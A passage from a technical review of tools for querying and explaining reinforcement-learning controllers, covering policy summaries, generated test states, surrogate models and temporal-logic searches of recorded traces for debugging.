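Only Agent 1's record could be complete. For every agent from 3 upwards, the record leaves out nearly everything the controller might receive.

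This measure is harsh because traffic will never produce most of those states. A fairer test would set aside ten of the 100 runs and measure what share of their decisions fall in states that the other 90 runs contain. A share of 95% would mean that the record describes ordinary traffic well. If the share were only 5%, nearly every moment would be new, and a query that fixes many cells would usually find no case. The paper has the data for such a check but doesn't report one.

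Low coverage does less harm to queries that fix few variables. Agent 7's third row fixes one variable out of 56 and is probably based on thousands of cases. Rare combinations have few or no recorded cases, but a crossing that has passed every ordinary test is more likely to have a fault there.

### Agents 2 and 3

The study's one surprise was that Agents 2 and 3 performed poorly in training compared with Agent 1, which receives less information. The paper suggests that the cells may be the cause, because they give the same value for a passing car as for a queue. It adds that information from further down the road, which Agent 10 receives, makes the two easier to distinguish. The paper reports no query that tests this explanation, although the tool is meant for investigating unexpected results like this one.

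The explanation is incomplete. Agent 1 receives a single cell per movement and has the same trouble. Agent 2's network could also have learned to ignore its second cells, and it would then have done exactly as well as Agent 1. The extra cells therefore did not lower the best result Agent 2 could reach, so the shortfall must come from training or chance.

The guess could still be right. A car at 50 km/h crosses 7 metres in about half a second and 21 metres in a second and a half, so at the moment of decision a passing car is about three times as likely to be in Agent 3's cells as in Agent 1's. The second and third cells might add more of these false alarms without revealing much about the length of the queue, and Agent 3 might not have learned to tell passing cars from queued ones.

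Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. The paper plots one training curve per agent and mentions no repeated training, and Q-learning from a different random start can produce a noticeably better or worse controller. The curves also include the random actions the program took to explore. Training each agent several times and comparing the finished controllers on identical traffic would show whether the agents really differ.

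If the gap survives, a state-to-action query can test the guess directly. The query needs two variables that are missing from the published record but available in the simulator: the previous phase and whether the cars in a cell are standing still. It would select states where the last phase was EW, the only cars in the east and west cells are moving, and a car is standing at the north stop line, then measure how often the controller picks EW again. If the paper's explanation is right, Agents 2 and 3 should hold the green for passing cars more often than Agents 1 and 10 do. If all four agents have similar rates, the explanation is probably wrong.

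Feeding states to the networks would show whether the second cells affect Agent 2's choices. Agent 2 has 65,536 states, which fall into 256 groups, one for each pattern of first cells, and each group corresponds to one state of Agent 1. An engineer could run all the states through the network in moments and count how often changing the second cells changes the phase. If it rarely does, confusion about what occupies those cells can't explain Agent 2's lost reward. The same check on Agent 3 takes about 17 million inputs, which is still practical.

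Neither query can distinguish the paper's tentative explanation from a rival one, that Agents 2 and 3 had too little training for their larger number of states. (The rival explanation has its own difficulty, since Agent 10 had vastly more states and the same 100 training runs.) Telling the two apart requires forcing actions. Wherever Agents 1 and 2 would choose differently, the simulator can run twice from the same moment, with the same cars still to arrive. One run starts with Agent 1's phase and the other with Agent 2's, and Agent 1 controls both from then on. The difference in waiting time between the runs is the effect of that one choice. If the Agent 2 choices that add waiting time mostly come when moving cars occupy its cells, the paper's explanation is right. If they mostly come in states that seldom came up in Agent 2's training, whether or not the cars were moving, more training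 should close the gap.

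## Asking in which states the controller takes a given action

When a user fixes an action, the traffic-light tool gives a separate probability for every cell, which can mean reading 80 numbers. A sentence such as "east-west gets green when a car is waiting there and the north road is empty" would be much easier to compare with what the user expects. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that produces such sentences for robots. It answers three kinds of question: "When do you do X?", "What do you do when Y?" and "Why didn't you do X?"

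### From a log to a sentence

The programmer first marks which functions in the robot's code count as actions and which variables describe the state. While the robot runs, the system logs every call to a marked function with the current values of the marked variables. The system doesn't inspect how the program chose the action, so it works for both hand-written rules and neural networks.

The system builds a graph from this log. Each distinct state is a node, and each action is an arrow to the state that followed, with a probability calculated from counts in the log. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapted the method to teams of robots. Its smallest search-and-rescue example, with three robots and six predicates, produced a graph of 63 states and 577 transitions.

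The programmer also writes the predicates and attaches a phrase to each, such as "the gap is short" for a distance under 10 metres. When a user types a question, the system matches it to a template like "When do you ...?" and searches the known actions or predicates for the words that fill the blank.

Suppose a car's controller has two actions, brake and drive on, and the programmer has written three predicates. The log contains all eight combinations:

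| Pedestrian ahead | Gap is short | Driving fast | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes or no | yes or no | brake |
| no | yes | yes | brake |
| no | yes | no | drive on |
| no | no | yes or no | drive on |

For "When do you brake?", the system divides the states into the five where the controller brakes and the three where it doesn't. It then uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm to look for the shortest Boolean combination of predicates that is true in all five and false in all three. The algorithm repeatedly merges states that differ in a single predicate. The four states with a pedestrian merge into "pedestrian ahead", because the other two predicates don't change the action there. The remaining braking state merges with one of those four into "gap is short and driving fast". These two patterns cover all the braking states, and a language template turns them into "I brake when a pedestrian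 is ahead, or when the gap is short and I am driving fast."

The question "What do you do when the gap is short?" is a state-to-action query. The system selects the four states with a short gap and collects the actions taken in them, so it doesn't need such a search.

The question "Why didn't you brake?" refers to one state, such as the moment when the car rolled slowly up to the vehicle in front. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites the view that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Here, the question contrasts this state with those in which the car does brake. The system looks for a short description that fits this state and none of the braking states, and finds "no pedestrian is ahead and I am not driving fast".

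A user who is looking for the fault can see it in both sentences. A car should brake for a short gap at low speed too, so "and I am driving fast" doesn't belong in the first answer, and driving slowly isn't a valid reason in the second. The system doesn't flag either problem. It also describes only how the recorded states differ, so an engineer still has to test the controller on altered states to find out which difference affects its action.

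Hayes and Shah demonstrated their system on three kinds of controller. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt used hand-written conditional logic. A delivery robot in a grid world used tabular reinforcement learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. In the third task, cart-pole, a deep reinforcement learning controller moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. In the inspection example, a user asks why the robot didn't inspect a gear. The system's answer is that the camera didn't see one, and that the robot inspects a gear when the gantry has placed it and it is less than 0.3 metres from the centre of the belt. A user who can see a gear on the belt then knows to check the camera and the gear's position before changing the control code.

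Hayes and Shah present the system as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults, but their demonstrations were worked examples, and they ran no user study to test whether non-experts could do this.

### Short sentences and exact ones

The answer "I brake when a pedestrian is ahead or the gap is short" is shorter than the exact one and covers all five braking states. It is wrong for one of the eight states, a short gap at low speed with no pedestrian. That is the state in which the controller is faulty, so a user given only this answer would miss the fault. The error may not be small either, because a car in slow traffic might spend much of its time in that state.

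An even shorter answer, "I brake when a pedestrian is ahead", has the opposite problem. The car brakes in every state the answer covers, but it also brakes for a short gap at speed, which the answer leaves out.

An exact search can also produce the short, wrong sentence. In the pseudocode of Boggess and colleagues, the Quine-McCluskey step receives a list of states with the action and a list of states without it. Such a search can normally count a state on neither list as having the action or not, whichever gives the shorter formula. If the log contained no slow driving with a short gap, "pedestrian ahead or gap is short" would fit every recorded state, and the search would return it instead of the longer formula. The user would then read a claim about braking in a situation that the log does not cover.

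Exact searches also require a lot of computation. The worst-case amount grows with 3^n / ln n, where n is the number of predicates. This expression is about 400 for six predicates and more than a billion for 20.

Hayes later worked on a method that needs less computation. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) turns the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers (here 1 for using a predicate and 0 for leaving it out). Each predicate has a weight, such as the length of its phrase, and the solver picks the set with the lowest total weight that covers all the target states. The program's size grows linearly with the number of predicates, but the problem is still NP-hard, so some cases may take very long to solve.

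Their program is designed to accept inexact descriptions because it is meant for advising people. In their example, a visitor to a burning building may not know where Conference Room 3 is but can act on "the north half of the building is on fire". This overstates the extent of the fire, but does little harm as long as the visitor's way out doesn't run through the north half. The program therefore adds a large penalty L for each state on the desired route that the description wrongly covers, and no penalty for wrongly covering other states.

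Debugging has no such route to protect, because any wrongly covered state might be the fault. An engineer could adapt the program by applying the penalty to every recorded state in which the car doesn't brake. If each phrase adds 1 to a sentence's score, the exact braking sentence scores 3 (three phrases and no errors) and the shorter one scores 2 + L. The solver picks the lower score, so it chooses the exact sentence whenever L is above 1. Whatever the setting, the interface could list the exceptions under the sentence, so the user sees "gap is short, driving slowly: does not brake" and can judge whether it matters.

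Even an exact sentence can express only what its predicates can. *BXRL* (2026) criticises another query tool, ASQ-IT, because its true-or-false predicates can't express gradual behaviour. The three predicates above have the same limit, so no combination of them can state that the car brakes harder as the gap closes.

### The commonest condition can be the wrong one

Some tools answer an action-to-state query by listing conditions and how often each one holds when the controller takes the action. The list can mislead even when its numbers are correct.

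Suppose a car's driving record covers 10,000 moments, and the car brakes in 500 of them, or 5%. There is fog in 5,000 moments, and the car brakes in 300 of them. A pedestrian is ahead in 200 moments, and the car brakes in all of them.

| Condition | Share of braking moments | Share of all moments | Ratio of the two | Chance of braking under this condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 6% |
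| Pedestrian ahead | 40% | 2% | 20 | 100% |

The car always brakes when a pedestrian is ahead. It brakes in only 6% of foggy moments, barely above the 5% for all moments. Fog still tops the first column of numbers because it is present half the time. A user who sees only that column may conclude that fog makes the car brake, and spend time debugging how the car handles fog.

Checking the ratio column is the quickest way to avoid misreading the answer. The ratio is the same whether the user conditions on the state or on the action, because 60% / 50% equals 6% / 5%, and a value near 1 means that the condition gives almost no information about the action. Any tool that stores the traces can calculate it, so there is little reason not to show the base rate beside the answer. The traffic-light study gave no base rate for its query on the north-south phase.

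An exact Boolean search avoids this problem because it has to exclude the 4,700 moments with fog but no braking. The problem returns when a search for a short description rewards covering the braking moments without penalizing coverage of other moments. "Fog" then scores higher than "pedestrian" because it fits 60% of the braking moments, while "pedestrian" fits only 40%.

The 100% figure for pedestrians covers only 200 of the 500 braking moments. A fault is more likely to be among the other 300, which are still unexplained. The natural next query selects the moments with braking and no pedestrian, and again compares each condition's share with its base rate. If most of the 300 are on an empty road, the engineer has found a likely fault.

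### Teams of robots

Boggess and colleagues found that Hayes and Shah's method works poorly for several robots at once. In one of their examples, a drone can rescue a victim only together with a ground robot. To explain when the drone rescues the victim, a direct adaptation of the method generated the answer that it does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the answer omits the need for a ground robot to help. The search looks only for conditions that separate the two lists of states, and these presumably did so by chance.

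The adaptation was also slow. With four or five robots in search and rescue, it produced no answer to "when" and "why not" questions within an hour. Boggess and colleagues used knowledge of the task to add filters that keep only the relevant robots, predicates and combinations of actions. The filtered version answered the same questions in under a tenth of a second. Its answers were also easier to use. On average, the 116 participants correctly answered 5.2 out of 6 questions about the robots' behaviour with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones.

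Filters seem well suited to those questions, which were about what the robots would do. They are risky for debugging because they remove whatever the designers believe is irrelevant. If a drone had learned to hold back whenever a ground robot detected a fire, the filter would delete the condition that exposed the fault. Similarly, the filter on actions counts a state as a rescue only if a drone and a ground robot both act, so a drone that pointlessly attempts rescues alone would appear under "does not rescue". If the team is small enough for the unfiltered version to finish, an engineer could run both versions and look at the conditions that only the unfiltered one reports.

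A successor, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025), deals with robots that each act on their own observations, without a shared clock, so the record often doesn't show which of two tasks came first. The answer includes this uncertainty. If task A always came before task C in the record, but the order of B and C is unknown, the answer is that A "must" be completed for C and that B "may" need to be.

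In the largest search-and-rescue setting, this method answered "when" questions with nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. An adapted version of Hayes and Shah's method gave 54 conditions, all presented as certain. In a warehouse setting with four robots and 19 tasks, this method gave 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which avoids overstating certainty but is of little use for debugging.

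"Must" is also too strong for the evidence. A came first in the recorded runs, and nobody has tried C without A. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) makes the related point that the 2022 method's answers look like explanations of particular decisions but describe likely paths, not a particular run of the system.

### Generating states instead of retrieving them

All these methods search states that have already occurred, whereas *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) generates new ones. Its controllers take images as input, so predicates would be hard to write by hand, and a user can judge the generated states by looking at them.

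The method starts by training a generator on 10,000 frames recorded while the controller plays. An encoder compresses each frame to a point in a 100-dimensional space, and a decoder turns these points back into frames. Ordinary generators of this kind blur small details like the ball in Pong, so the training gives extra weight to the pixels that most affect the controller's output. It also penalises the generator when the controller's output for a rebuilt frame differs from its output for the original.

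The user then chooses a target, for instance a high estimated value for the action "brake". Starting from a random point x in the compressed space, the program adjusts x step by step to minimise

E(x) = T(π(g(x))) + α × R(x)

where g(x) is the generated frame, π is the controller's output for it and T is a score that falls as the output gets closer to the target. R(x) grows as x moves away from the region that the recorded frames occupy, and α sets how much this counts. Without the generator, the same kind of optimisation applied directly to pixels produced images far from anything in the game.

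In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface for air, Rupprecht and colleagues generated states for each action. Many showed an almost empty oxygen meter. These low-oxygen states appeared for every action, not just "up", which suggested that the controller had not learned to surface when air ran short. The researchers then let it play several games, and suffocation was the main cause of death. They concede that someone could have found this in the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a handful of generated ones took far less work.

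They also tested a simulated car. The states generated for "brake" mostly showed other cars and people, but one of the three randomly chosen samples they published showed an empty road. They identified the unnecessary braking there as a flaw.

In a second driving experiment, the controller trained among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. Rupprecht and colleagues then asked for states that the controller rated as dangerous, meaning that even the best action had a low estimated value. The results contained traffic lights and other cars but no imminent collision with a person. The researchers suspected that the controller had not learned that hitting people was bad. They tested it among pedestrians who walked into the road looking at their phones, and it ran them over.

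The test with distracted pedestrians confirmed the suspected fault, but the generated states were weak evidence for it. If the generator learned from the same careful pedestrians, it had few or no examples of a person stepping in front of the car, and might have been unable to generate such a state however the controller rated it.

Generated states can differ substantially from the recorded frames. When Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated state with its nearest training frame, 73% differed clearly in more than a fifth of their pixels. But a new image may not show a possible situation, and the controller may not respond to it as it would to a real frame. As a check, they let controllers play from rebuilt frames instead of the originals. The average score stayed at 14 in Pong but fell from 64 to 31 in the game Q*bert, so the rebuilt Q*bert frames had lost something the controller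 needed.

The method also doesn't show how often a state occurs. The program looks for states that fit the target especially well, so a state in which the controller brakes on an empty road might occur every minute or never occur outside the generator. To find the base rate, the user has to go back to the traces or run the simulator from similar situations.

Recent work on navigation generates whole environments instead of single images, which makes impossible states easier to exclude. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) starts from a known weakness in a controller, such as trouble with targets out of sight for much of the route. It varies the starting point or the layout to produce more such cases, and discards any in which the scene can't support the target's position or no valid path exists. It then runs the controller in the remaining environments and keeps the difficult but solvable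 ones for retraining. An engineer who only wanted to map the fault would also keep those in which the controller always fails.

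## Setting the state by hand and reading the action

An engineer who already suspects that the controller mishandles a particular situation, such as a robot passing a box while it carries another, doesn't need a program to find or generate states. The engineer can describe the situation directly and see which action the controller takes. This is the feeding operation described earlier, done through a graphical interface. It works even when no trace contains a matching case, but the situation described may be impossible.

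### Entering a state and asking why

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual interface for people who don't know reinforcement learning. A program extracts the states from the trained controller, along with the action it takes in each one and the reward and Q-value of every available action. The interface displays this data in eight linked panels. Two bar charts show how often each action and reward occurs, and a map shows each state as a dot, coloured by action, with similar states close together. The user picks states from a list or clicks "customize" and types in the values. Each chosen state appears with one rectangle per action, coloured by Q-value, and a border around the action the controller prefers. Another panel plays the run from that state to the goal.

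The list starts with the states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the highest Q-value in the state minus the average over all actions. If four actions have Q-values of 10, 9, 9 and 8, the result is 1, and if they have 10, −30, −30 and −30, it is 30. The Q-values are the controller's own estimates, so the order can mislead. A driving controller that has never learned that hitting people is bad may give all actions similar Q-values when a pedestrian is ahead, which would put that state at the bottom of the list.

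The user clicks the preferred action to ask "Why?", drags from it to another action to ask "Why not?", and clicks an action's icon to ask "When?". The program answers using a decision tree fitted to the extracted states. The tree is a flowchart of tests on single variables that ends in an action. For "Why?", the program follows the state's path through the tree and combines the tests into one rule, with a range for each variable. For "Why not?", it finds the nearest state in which the controller takes the other action and displays the rules for both states. For "When?", it displays the three rules for that action that cover the most states, so a fault in a rare situation may not appear.

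"Nearest" means the smallest straight-line distance between the two lists of values. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the values, and without rescaling, a cell count in the thousands would affect the distance far more than a variable that runs from 0 to 10.

Mishra and colleagues demonstrate the questions on a robot that carries two boxes to a goal on a 4 × 4 grid. The robot can hold both, but its controller has learned to carry one at a time. In the demonstration, a user notices that in one run the robot passes the second box without picking it up. He loads that state and sees that the Q-value for picking up the box is slightly lower than the Q-value for moving east. He asks "Why not pick up?" and gets two rules, which differ in the robot's remaining capacity. The answer to "When do you pick up?" then confirms that the robot picks up a box only when its hands are empty.

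The user now knows what the controller does, but the Q-values don't settle whether it is right. Each step costs 1 point, picking up a box earns 20 and delivering one earns 350, so a second trip mostly adds cost. Picking up the box at once should be worth more, unless the controller would handle two boxes badly afterwards. Either the estimate is wrong or the controller has a weakness in states it avoids. Forcing the pick-up in the simulator would show which. (The group also knew about the behaviour beforehand, so the demonstration illustrates the questions without testing whether a user would find an unknown fault.)

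*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the interface needs state variables a person can interpret. Entering a camera image by hand, pixel by pixel, would be impractical.

### Posing a body and reading a formula

Typing values is also awkward for a jointed robot, because few people can picture a body from a list of angles. The tool that comes with *ORCAID* has sliders for the positions and velocities of a simulated body, and a drawing of the body changes as the user moves them. It also shows which region of the state space the pose belongs to, the conditions that define that region, the formula for the action there, and the formula's current output.

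The regions and formulas make up the surrogate. To build it, the program runs the original controller, groups the visited states into clusters and samples new states by adding random noise to the cluster centres. It records the original controller's action in each new state. It then divides the state space with conditions that can combine several variables, such as "0.7 × angle − 0.6 × speed is above 0.4", and fits a linear formula to the actions in each region. Finally, it merges neighbouring regions when one formula fits both well enough.

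The paper's example is Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Two rules were enough to match the original controller's performance. With position x and velocity v scaled from 0 to 1, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other. The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the car pushes right in one region and left in the other, which is easy to compare with what a person would do.

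The paper measures how closely the surrogate matches the original by the reward the surrogate earns when it controls the body in place of the original, as a share of the original's reward, and by the mean squared difference between their actions on test states. The size in the last column is the number of coefficients and conditions a reader would have to take in.

| Task | Share of the original's reward | Mean squared error | Size |
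|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 0.017 | 24 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 0.024 | 59 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 0.071 | 316 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% | 0.015 | 19 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% | 0.012 | 146 |
| Reacher | 80% | 0.003 | 457 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 0.059 | 62 |
| Hopper | 89% | 0.051 | 720 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 0.051 | 3,215 |

The surrogate matches the controller well on the simple tasks and less closely on the walking bodies. For Half Cheetah, a running body with six motors, an error of 0.051 means that the surrogate typically misses a motor's command by at least 0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1. The surrogate's 3,215 parts are also too many to read in full, though the tool shows only the region that applies to the current pose.

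Reacher has the smallest error and one of the lowest rewards. The paper attributes such cases to small differences that build up as the surrogate moves the body into states the original would not have reached. The error is therefore more relevant than the reward for a user inspecting one pose at a time, although it is still an average over many poses.

### Moving from training errors to states

Both tools leave the user to guess which state is worth setting. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes Vizarel, a tool that gives researchers who train controllers a starting point. They move through recorded states instead of composing their own, guided by the errors in the controller's estimates of future reward.

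This error is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the quantity in brackets in the Q-learning rule for the traffic lights. It is large when the reward and the next state turn out much better or worse than estimated. Vizarel displays the stored experiences as dots on a flat map, with similar ones close together and larger dots for larger errors. Hovering over a dot shows a picture of the state. Selecting it shows the whole run with the error plotted at each step, so the user can look at the moments just before a peak. Line plots of actions and rewards can sit beside the picture.

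The researcher loads a saved version of the controller, runs it for a chosen number of episodes, picks the views to display and looks for states or stretches with high error. The researcher then changes the training procedure and retrains. In the group's walkthrough with Half Cheetah, the errors varied widely. The group took this as a sign that the critic, the network that estimates future reward, was overestimating, and suggested training algorithms that reduce overestimation. The walkthrough stops before any retraining, so it doesn't show whether the diagnosis was correct.

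The user can also draw a loop around a cluster of dots. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, 2020) lists the questions users can ask this way, including which actions the controller took in a group of similar states. This is a state-to-action query with a drawn shape instead of a predicate. The shape doesn't specify what the states have in common, so the user still has to find out. To help with this, another view compares the selected points variable by variable and highlights the variables that differ most among them.

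Stored training experience usually includes random actions and actions by earlier versions of the controller, so a wide spread of actions in a cluster needn't mean that the finished controller is erratic. A low TD error means only that the estimates agree with what was recorded. The driving controller that Rupprecht and colleagues tested had trained among careful pedestrians, so its records would have held few or no collisions to produce an error.

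### Impossible and unfamiliar states

Recorded states have the clear advantage over hand-made ones that they actually occurred. Sliders make it easy to combine values that never occur together, and a neural network returns an action for those combinations too.

Deshpande and colleagues describe the state of a pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright, by the sine and cosine of its angle from the vertical and its speed of rotation. Suppose that when the cosine is above 0.6, the controller balances the rod with a push of −2 times the sine, and that otherwise it swings the rod to gather speed. At a lean of 30 degrees, the sine is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.87, so the push is −1.

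A user who wants to see a steeper lean moves the sine slider to 0.9 and leaves the cosine at 0.87. No angle has these values, because the squares of a sine and cosine must add up to 1 and these add up to 1.57. The controller still applies a balancing push, now −1.8. The user reads the sine of 0.9 as a lean of 64 degrees, which looks too far for balancing, and mistakenly reports a fault. At 64 degrees the cosine would be 0.44, and the controller would have started swinging.

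Position and velocity can conflict in a similar way. In the standard version of Mountain Car, a wall at the left end of the track sets the car's velocity to zero when the car hits it. If a user starts with the car rolling left and moves only the position slider until the car touches the wall, the car is at the wall but still has a leftward velocity, a state the simulator never produces.

The simplest remedy is to build the controls from quantities that can vary independently. A single slider for the angle, from which the program calculates the sine and cosine, prevents the mistake with the rod. The sliders in ORCAID's tool control the simulator's own positions and velocities, which has much the same effect. They can still produce some impossible poses, such as a foot below the floor. The paper describes the tool as setting "any valid state" in one place and "any state" in another, and mentions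 no validity check. Where variables are linked by a rule rather than a formula, the program can reject states that break the rule. For the box-carrying robot, it should reject a state in which the robot holds a box while both boxes are on the floor.

A state can also be possible but very unlike anything in the traces. In that case, the display can show the nearest recorded states beside the hand-made one, with their actions and distances. This would also have alerted the user to the problem with the rod, because the closest real angle to a sine of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.87 is about 46 degrees, not 64. PolicyExplainer already searches for a nearest state to answer "Why not?", so this would be a small addition. The distances become less informative with many variables, because even the nearest recorded state may be far away.

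The importance of an odd action in an unfamiliar state depends on how that state could come about. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide states into three groups. On-policy states are those the controller has a non-negligible probability of reaching in its own runs. Off-policy states can be reached only by acting in some other way. Unreachable states are valid, meaning the environment's rules determine what happens next, but no way of acting leads to them from the usual starting point. The researchers don't expect a controller to cope with a random arrangement of pixels, which belongs to none of these groups.

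Their main example is Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns reward by travelling along line segments for the first time and has to avoid five enemies. They tested a controller that had always started from the same position, and filled in one segment before play began. This put the level slightly closer to completion, yet the controller's reward dropped to about a tenth of what it had been. They had changed the game itself, so the picture on the screen remained consistent, and they had not searched for a harmful change.

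This result makes it hard to dismiss odd actions just because a state is unfamiliar. A controller that fails after such a small change has probably learned something narrower than how to play the game, and it may fail after other small changes that occur in use. This particular failure doesn't matter, though, if every real game starts with an empty board. Witty and colleagues recommend choosing changes that match the variation expected where the controller will work. For a traffic light, a sensible test would close a lane rather than put a car in mid-air.

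They also describe ways to get unusual states without sliders. The simulator can run the controller for a while, force a few random actions and then let the controller continue. A person or a different controller can also control the first part of the run. The simulator reaches these states by following its own rules, so they are always possible. They suit questions about recovery, such as what a robot does after someone pushes it, but they give the engineer less control over the exact state than sliders do.

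A physically impossible state can still be worth testing if separate sensors supply the sine and the cosine, because one sensor may stick and produce such a state. The user then has to judge the action as a response to a broken sensor rather than to a rod at 64 degrees.

### Where a surrogate hides the fault

ORCAID's tool can also mislead on an ordinary pose, because the action it displays comes from the surrogate. A good average match with the controller does little to prevent this if the fault is confined to a small part of the state space.

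Suppose the original Mountain Car controller works well except in 2% of the states in one region, where it pushes with a force of 0.1 instead of 1. A formula that gives 1 in those states and is right everywhere else has a mean squared error of 0.02 × 0.9², or about 0.016. In the paper's experiments on this task, the program stopped dividing a region once the error was below 0.05. It would therefore not divide this region, and a user who set the car to one of the faulty states would see a normal push of 1.

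ORCAID has a refinement step to find states where the surrogate and the original disagree, but it could miss this disagreement too. The step lets the surrogate control the car, computes the action the original would have taken in each state, and adds a state to the training data if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds half the range of possible actions. For actions between −1 and 1, the difference must be above 1, so a state with a difference of 0.9 would not be added.

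The reward figures don't reveal such gaps either. On Inverted Double Pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist, an older rule-learning method, have the same mean squared error of 0.012, but ORCAID's surrogate earns 103% of the original's reward and Cubist's only 69%. The same average error can fall in harmless states or in critical ones. If ORCAID's small gain is real, its surrogate acts better than the original in some states, and a user who poses the body in one of them will see a good action where the original takes a worse one.

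The surrogate is least reliable at the borders between regions. In the middle of both ranges, where x and v are 0.5, the two Mountain Car formulas give 0.8 and −0.85. If the border passes through that point, the surrogate's output jumps by 1.65 there. The original neural network's output changes continuously, however steeply, so the surrogate must be wrong by about 0.8 or more on at least one side of the border. This affects one of the questions the paper suggests for the tool, "What is the policy at the edge of this region?"

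The user can check the surrogate by running the original controller on the same state and viewing both actions side by side. This takes a single pass through the original network, which whoever built the surrogate already has. If the two actions differ, the formula doesn't explain the original's action, which is the one to judge. If they agree, the user can move each slider a little and see whether both actions change by similar amounts, because a formula can give the right number at one point and still have the wrong slopes. An engineer can also run both models on a few thousand states from the region and search for faults first where their actions differ most.

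PolicyExplainer needs the same check on a smaller scale. Its actions and Q-values come from the controller, but its rules come from the decision tree. Mishra and colleagues fitted the tree as tightly as possible to all available states and report that it matches the controller in at least 99% of them. The box-carrying task has at least 4,950 states, judging by the state numbering, so the tree could be wrong in around 50. The program can detect these cases automatically by comparing the action at the end of the tree's path with the one the controller takes.

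That guarantee covers only the listed states. In a third demonstration, a controller chooses drugs for HIV patients. The variables are continuous, and the group kept only the 568 most important states the controller had encountered, so a patient's values entered by hand will usually fall between those states. The 99% figure doesn't cover such a patient, so the interface would have to run the original controller on the new values before anyone relies on the rule.

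## Asking about whole stretches of behaviour

Some faults appear only over a series of decisions, each of which looks normal on its own. For example, a traffic-light controller that chooses red every ten seconds, 60 times in a row, keeps a lone car waiting for ten minutes at an otherwise empty crossing. A car that keeps drifting between two lanes has the same kind of fault. To find these faults, a user has to ask how a stretch of behaviour begins, how it ends and what happens in between.

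### Describing a stretch

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool that searches recorded traces for such stretches and plays them as video clips. The paper's main example is a simulated four-lane highway, where the controller drives one car among many.

Before the first query, a program runs the controller in the simulator and saves the traces. An expert chooses the predicates and writes a short function for each. "Lane 1" is true when the car's sideways position is within a certain range, and "behind" is true when another car is further along in the same lane. The program applies these functions to every frame, so nobody has to label frames by hand.

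In early trials, participants typed their questions freely. One request, for a version based on the game Frogger, was "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log". A program can't search for that until someone decides how many seconds count as taking time. The group next tried a written template, then settled on drop-down menus. The user picks predicates for the first and last frames, and can add a constraint on the whole clip, such as that "behind" stays true or that it changes at some point. The highway menus allow 30,000 combinations, but participants still wanted to specify the car's speed and its distance from other cars, which the menus didn't allow.

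### Eventually, always and until

The program translates the menu choices into linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, which adds operators for time to the usual "and" and "not". Two clips of three frames each illustrate the time operators. In clip A, the car is in lane 1 with a clear road, then in lane 1 behind another car, then in lane 2 with a clear road. In clip B, it is in lane 1 with a clear road in all three frames.

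| Formula | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually "behind" | true | false |
| Always "lane 1" | false | true |
| "Lane 1" until "behind" | true | false |
| Next "lane 1" (lane 1 in the second frame) | true | true |

"Until" is the operator most likely to surprise people, because LTLf requires its second condition to come true at some point. In clip B, "the car stays in lane 1 until another car appears" is false, even though the car never leaves lane 1, because no other car appears.

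A user might ask for clips that start in lane 1 behind a car and end in lane 4, with "behind" changing along the way. The formula is

(lane 1 and behind) and eventually (not behind) and eventually always (lane 4)

Since a clip has a last frame, "eventually always lane 4" just means that the car is in lane 4 in that frame. If "behind" has to stay true instead, the formula is

(lane 1 and behind) and next (behind until lane 4)

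Users can read more into the menu wording than the formula requires. "Behind changes" holds as soon as the road ahead is clear for a single frame. This can happen because the car in front moved out of the way, or because the controller changed lanes and came up behind another car, but a user may take the phrase to mean that the controller overtook the car in front.

### Reading forwards, then backwards

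Any LTLf formula can be converted into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence one frame at a time and accepts when the frames so far satisfy the formula. The automaton is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and its current state records everything relevant from earlier frames. For a query that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, the state records little more than whether lane 1 has come up yet.

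Suppose a trace has eight frames, with the car in lanes 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The program first reads forwards, using an automaton that accepts as soon as some matching clip ends at the current frame. It accepts at frame 7, the first frame in lane 4, so the clip ends there. The program then reverses the automaton for the query and reads backwards from frame 7, through lanes 4, 3, 2 and 1. The reversed automaton accepts at frame 4, which is the start of the clip. The program returns frames 4 to 7 and resumes the search at frame 8. It reads each frame at most twice, so the search time grows in proportion to the length of the trace.

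Over ten queries, building the automata took an average of 1.155 seconds, searching the traces 0.191 seconds and producing the videos 0.391 seconds. With ten times as many traces, the search would take about two seconds, which is still acceptable. Long formulas are a bigger concern, because the size of the automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the menus keep formulas short.

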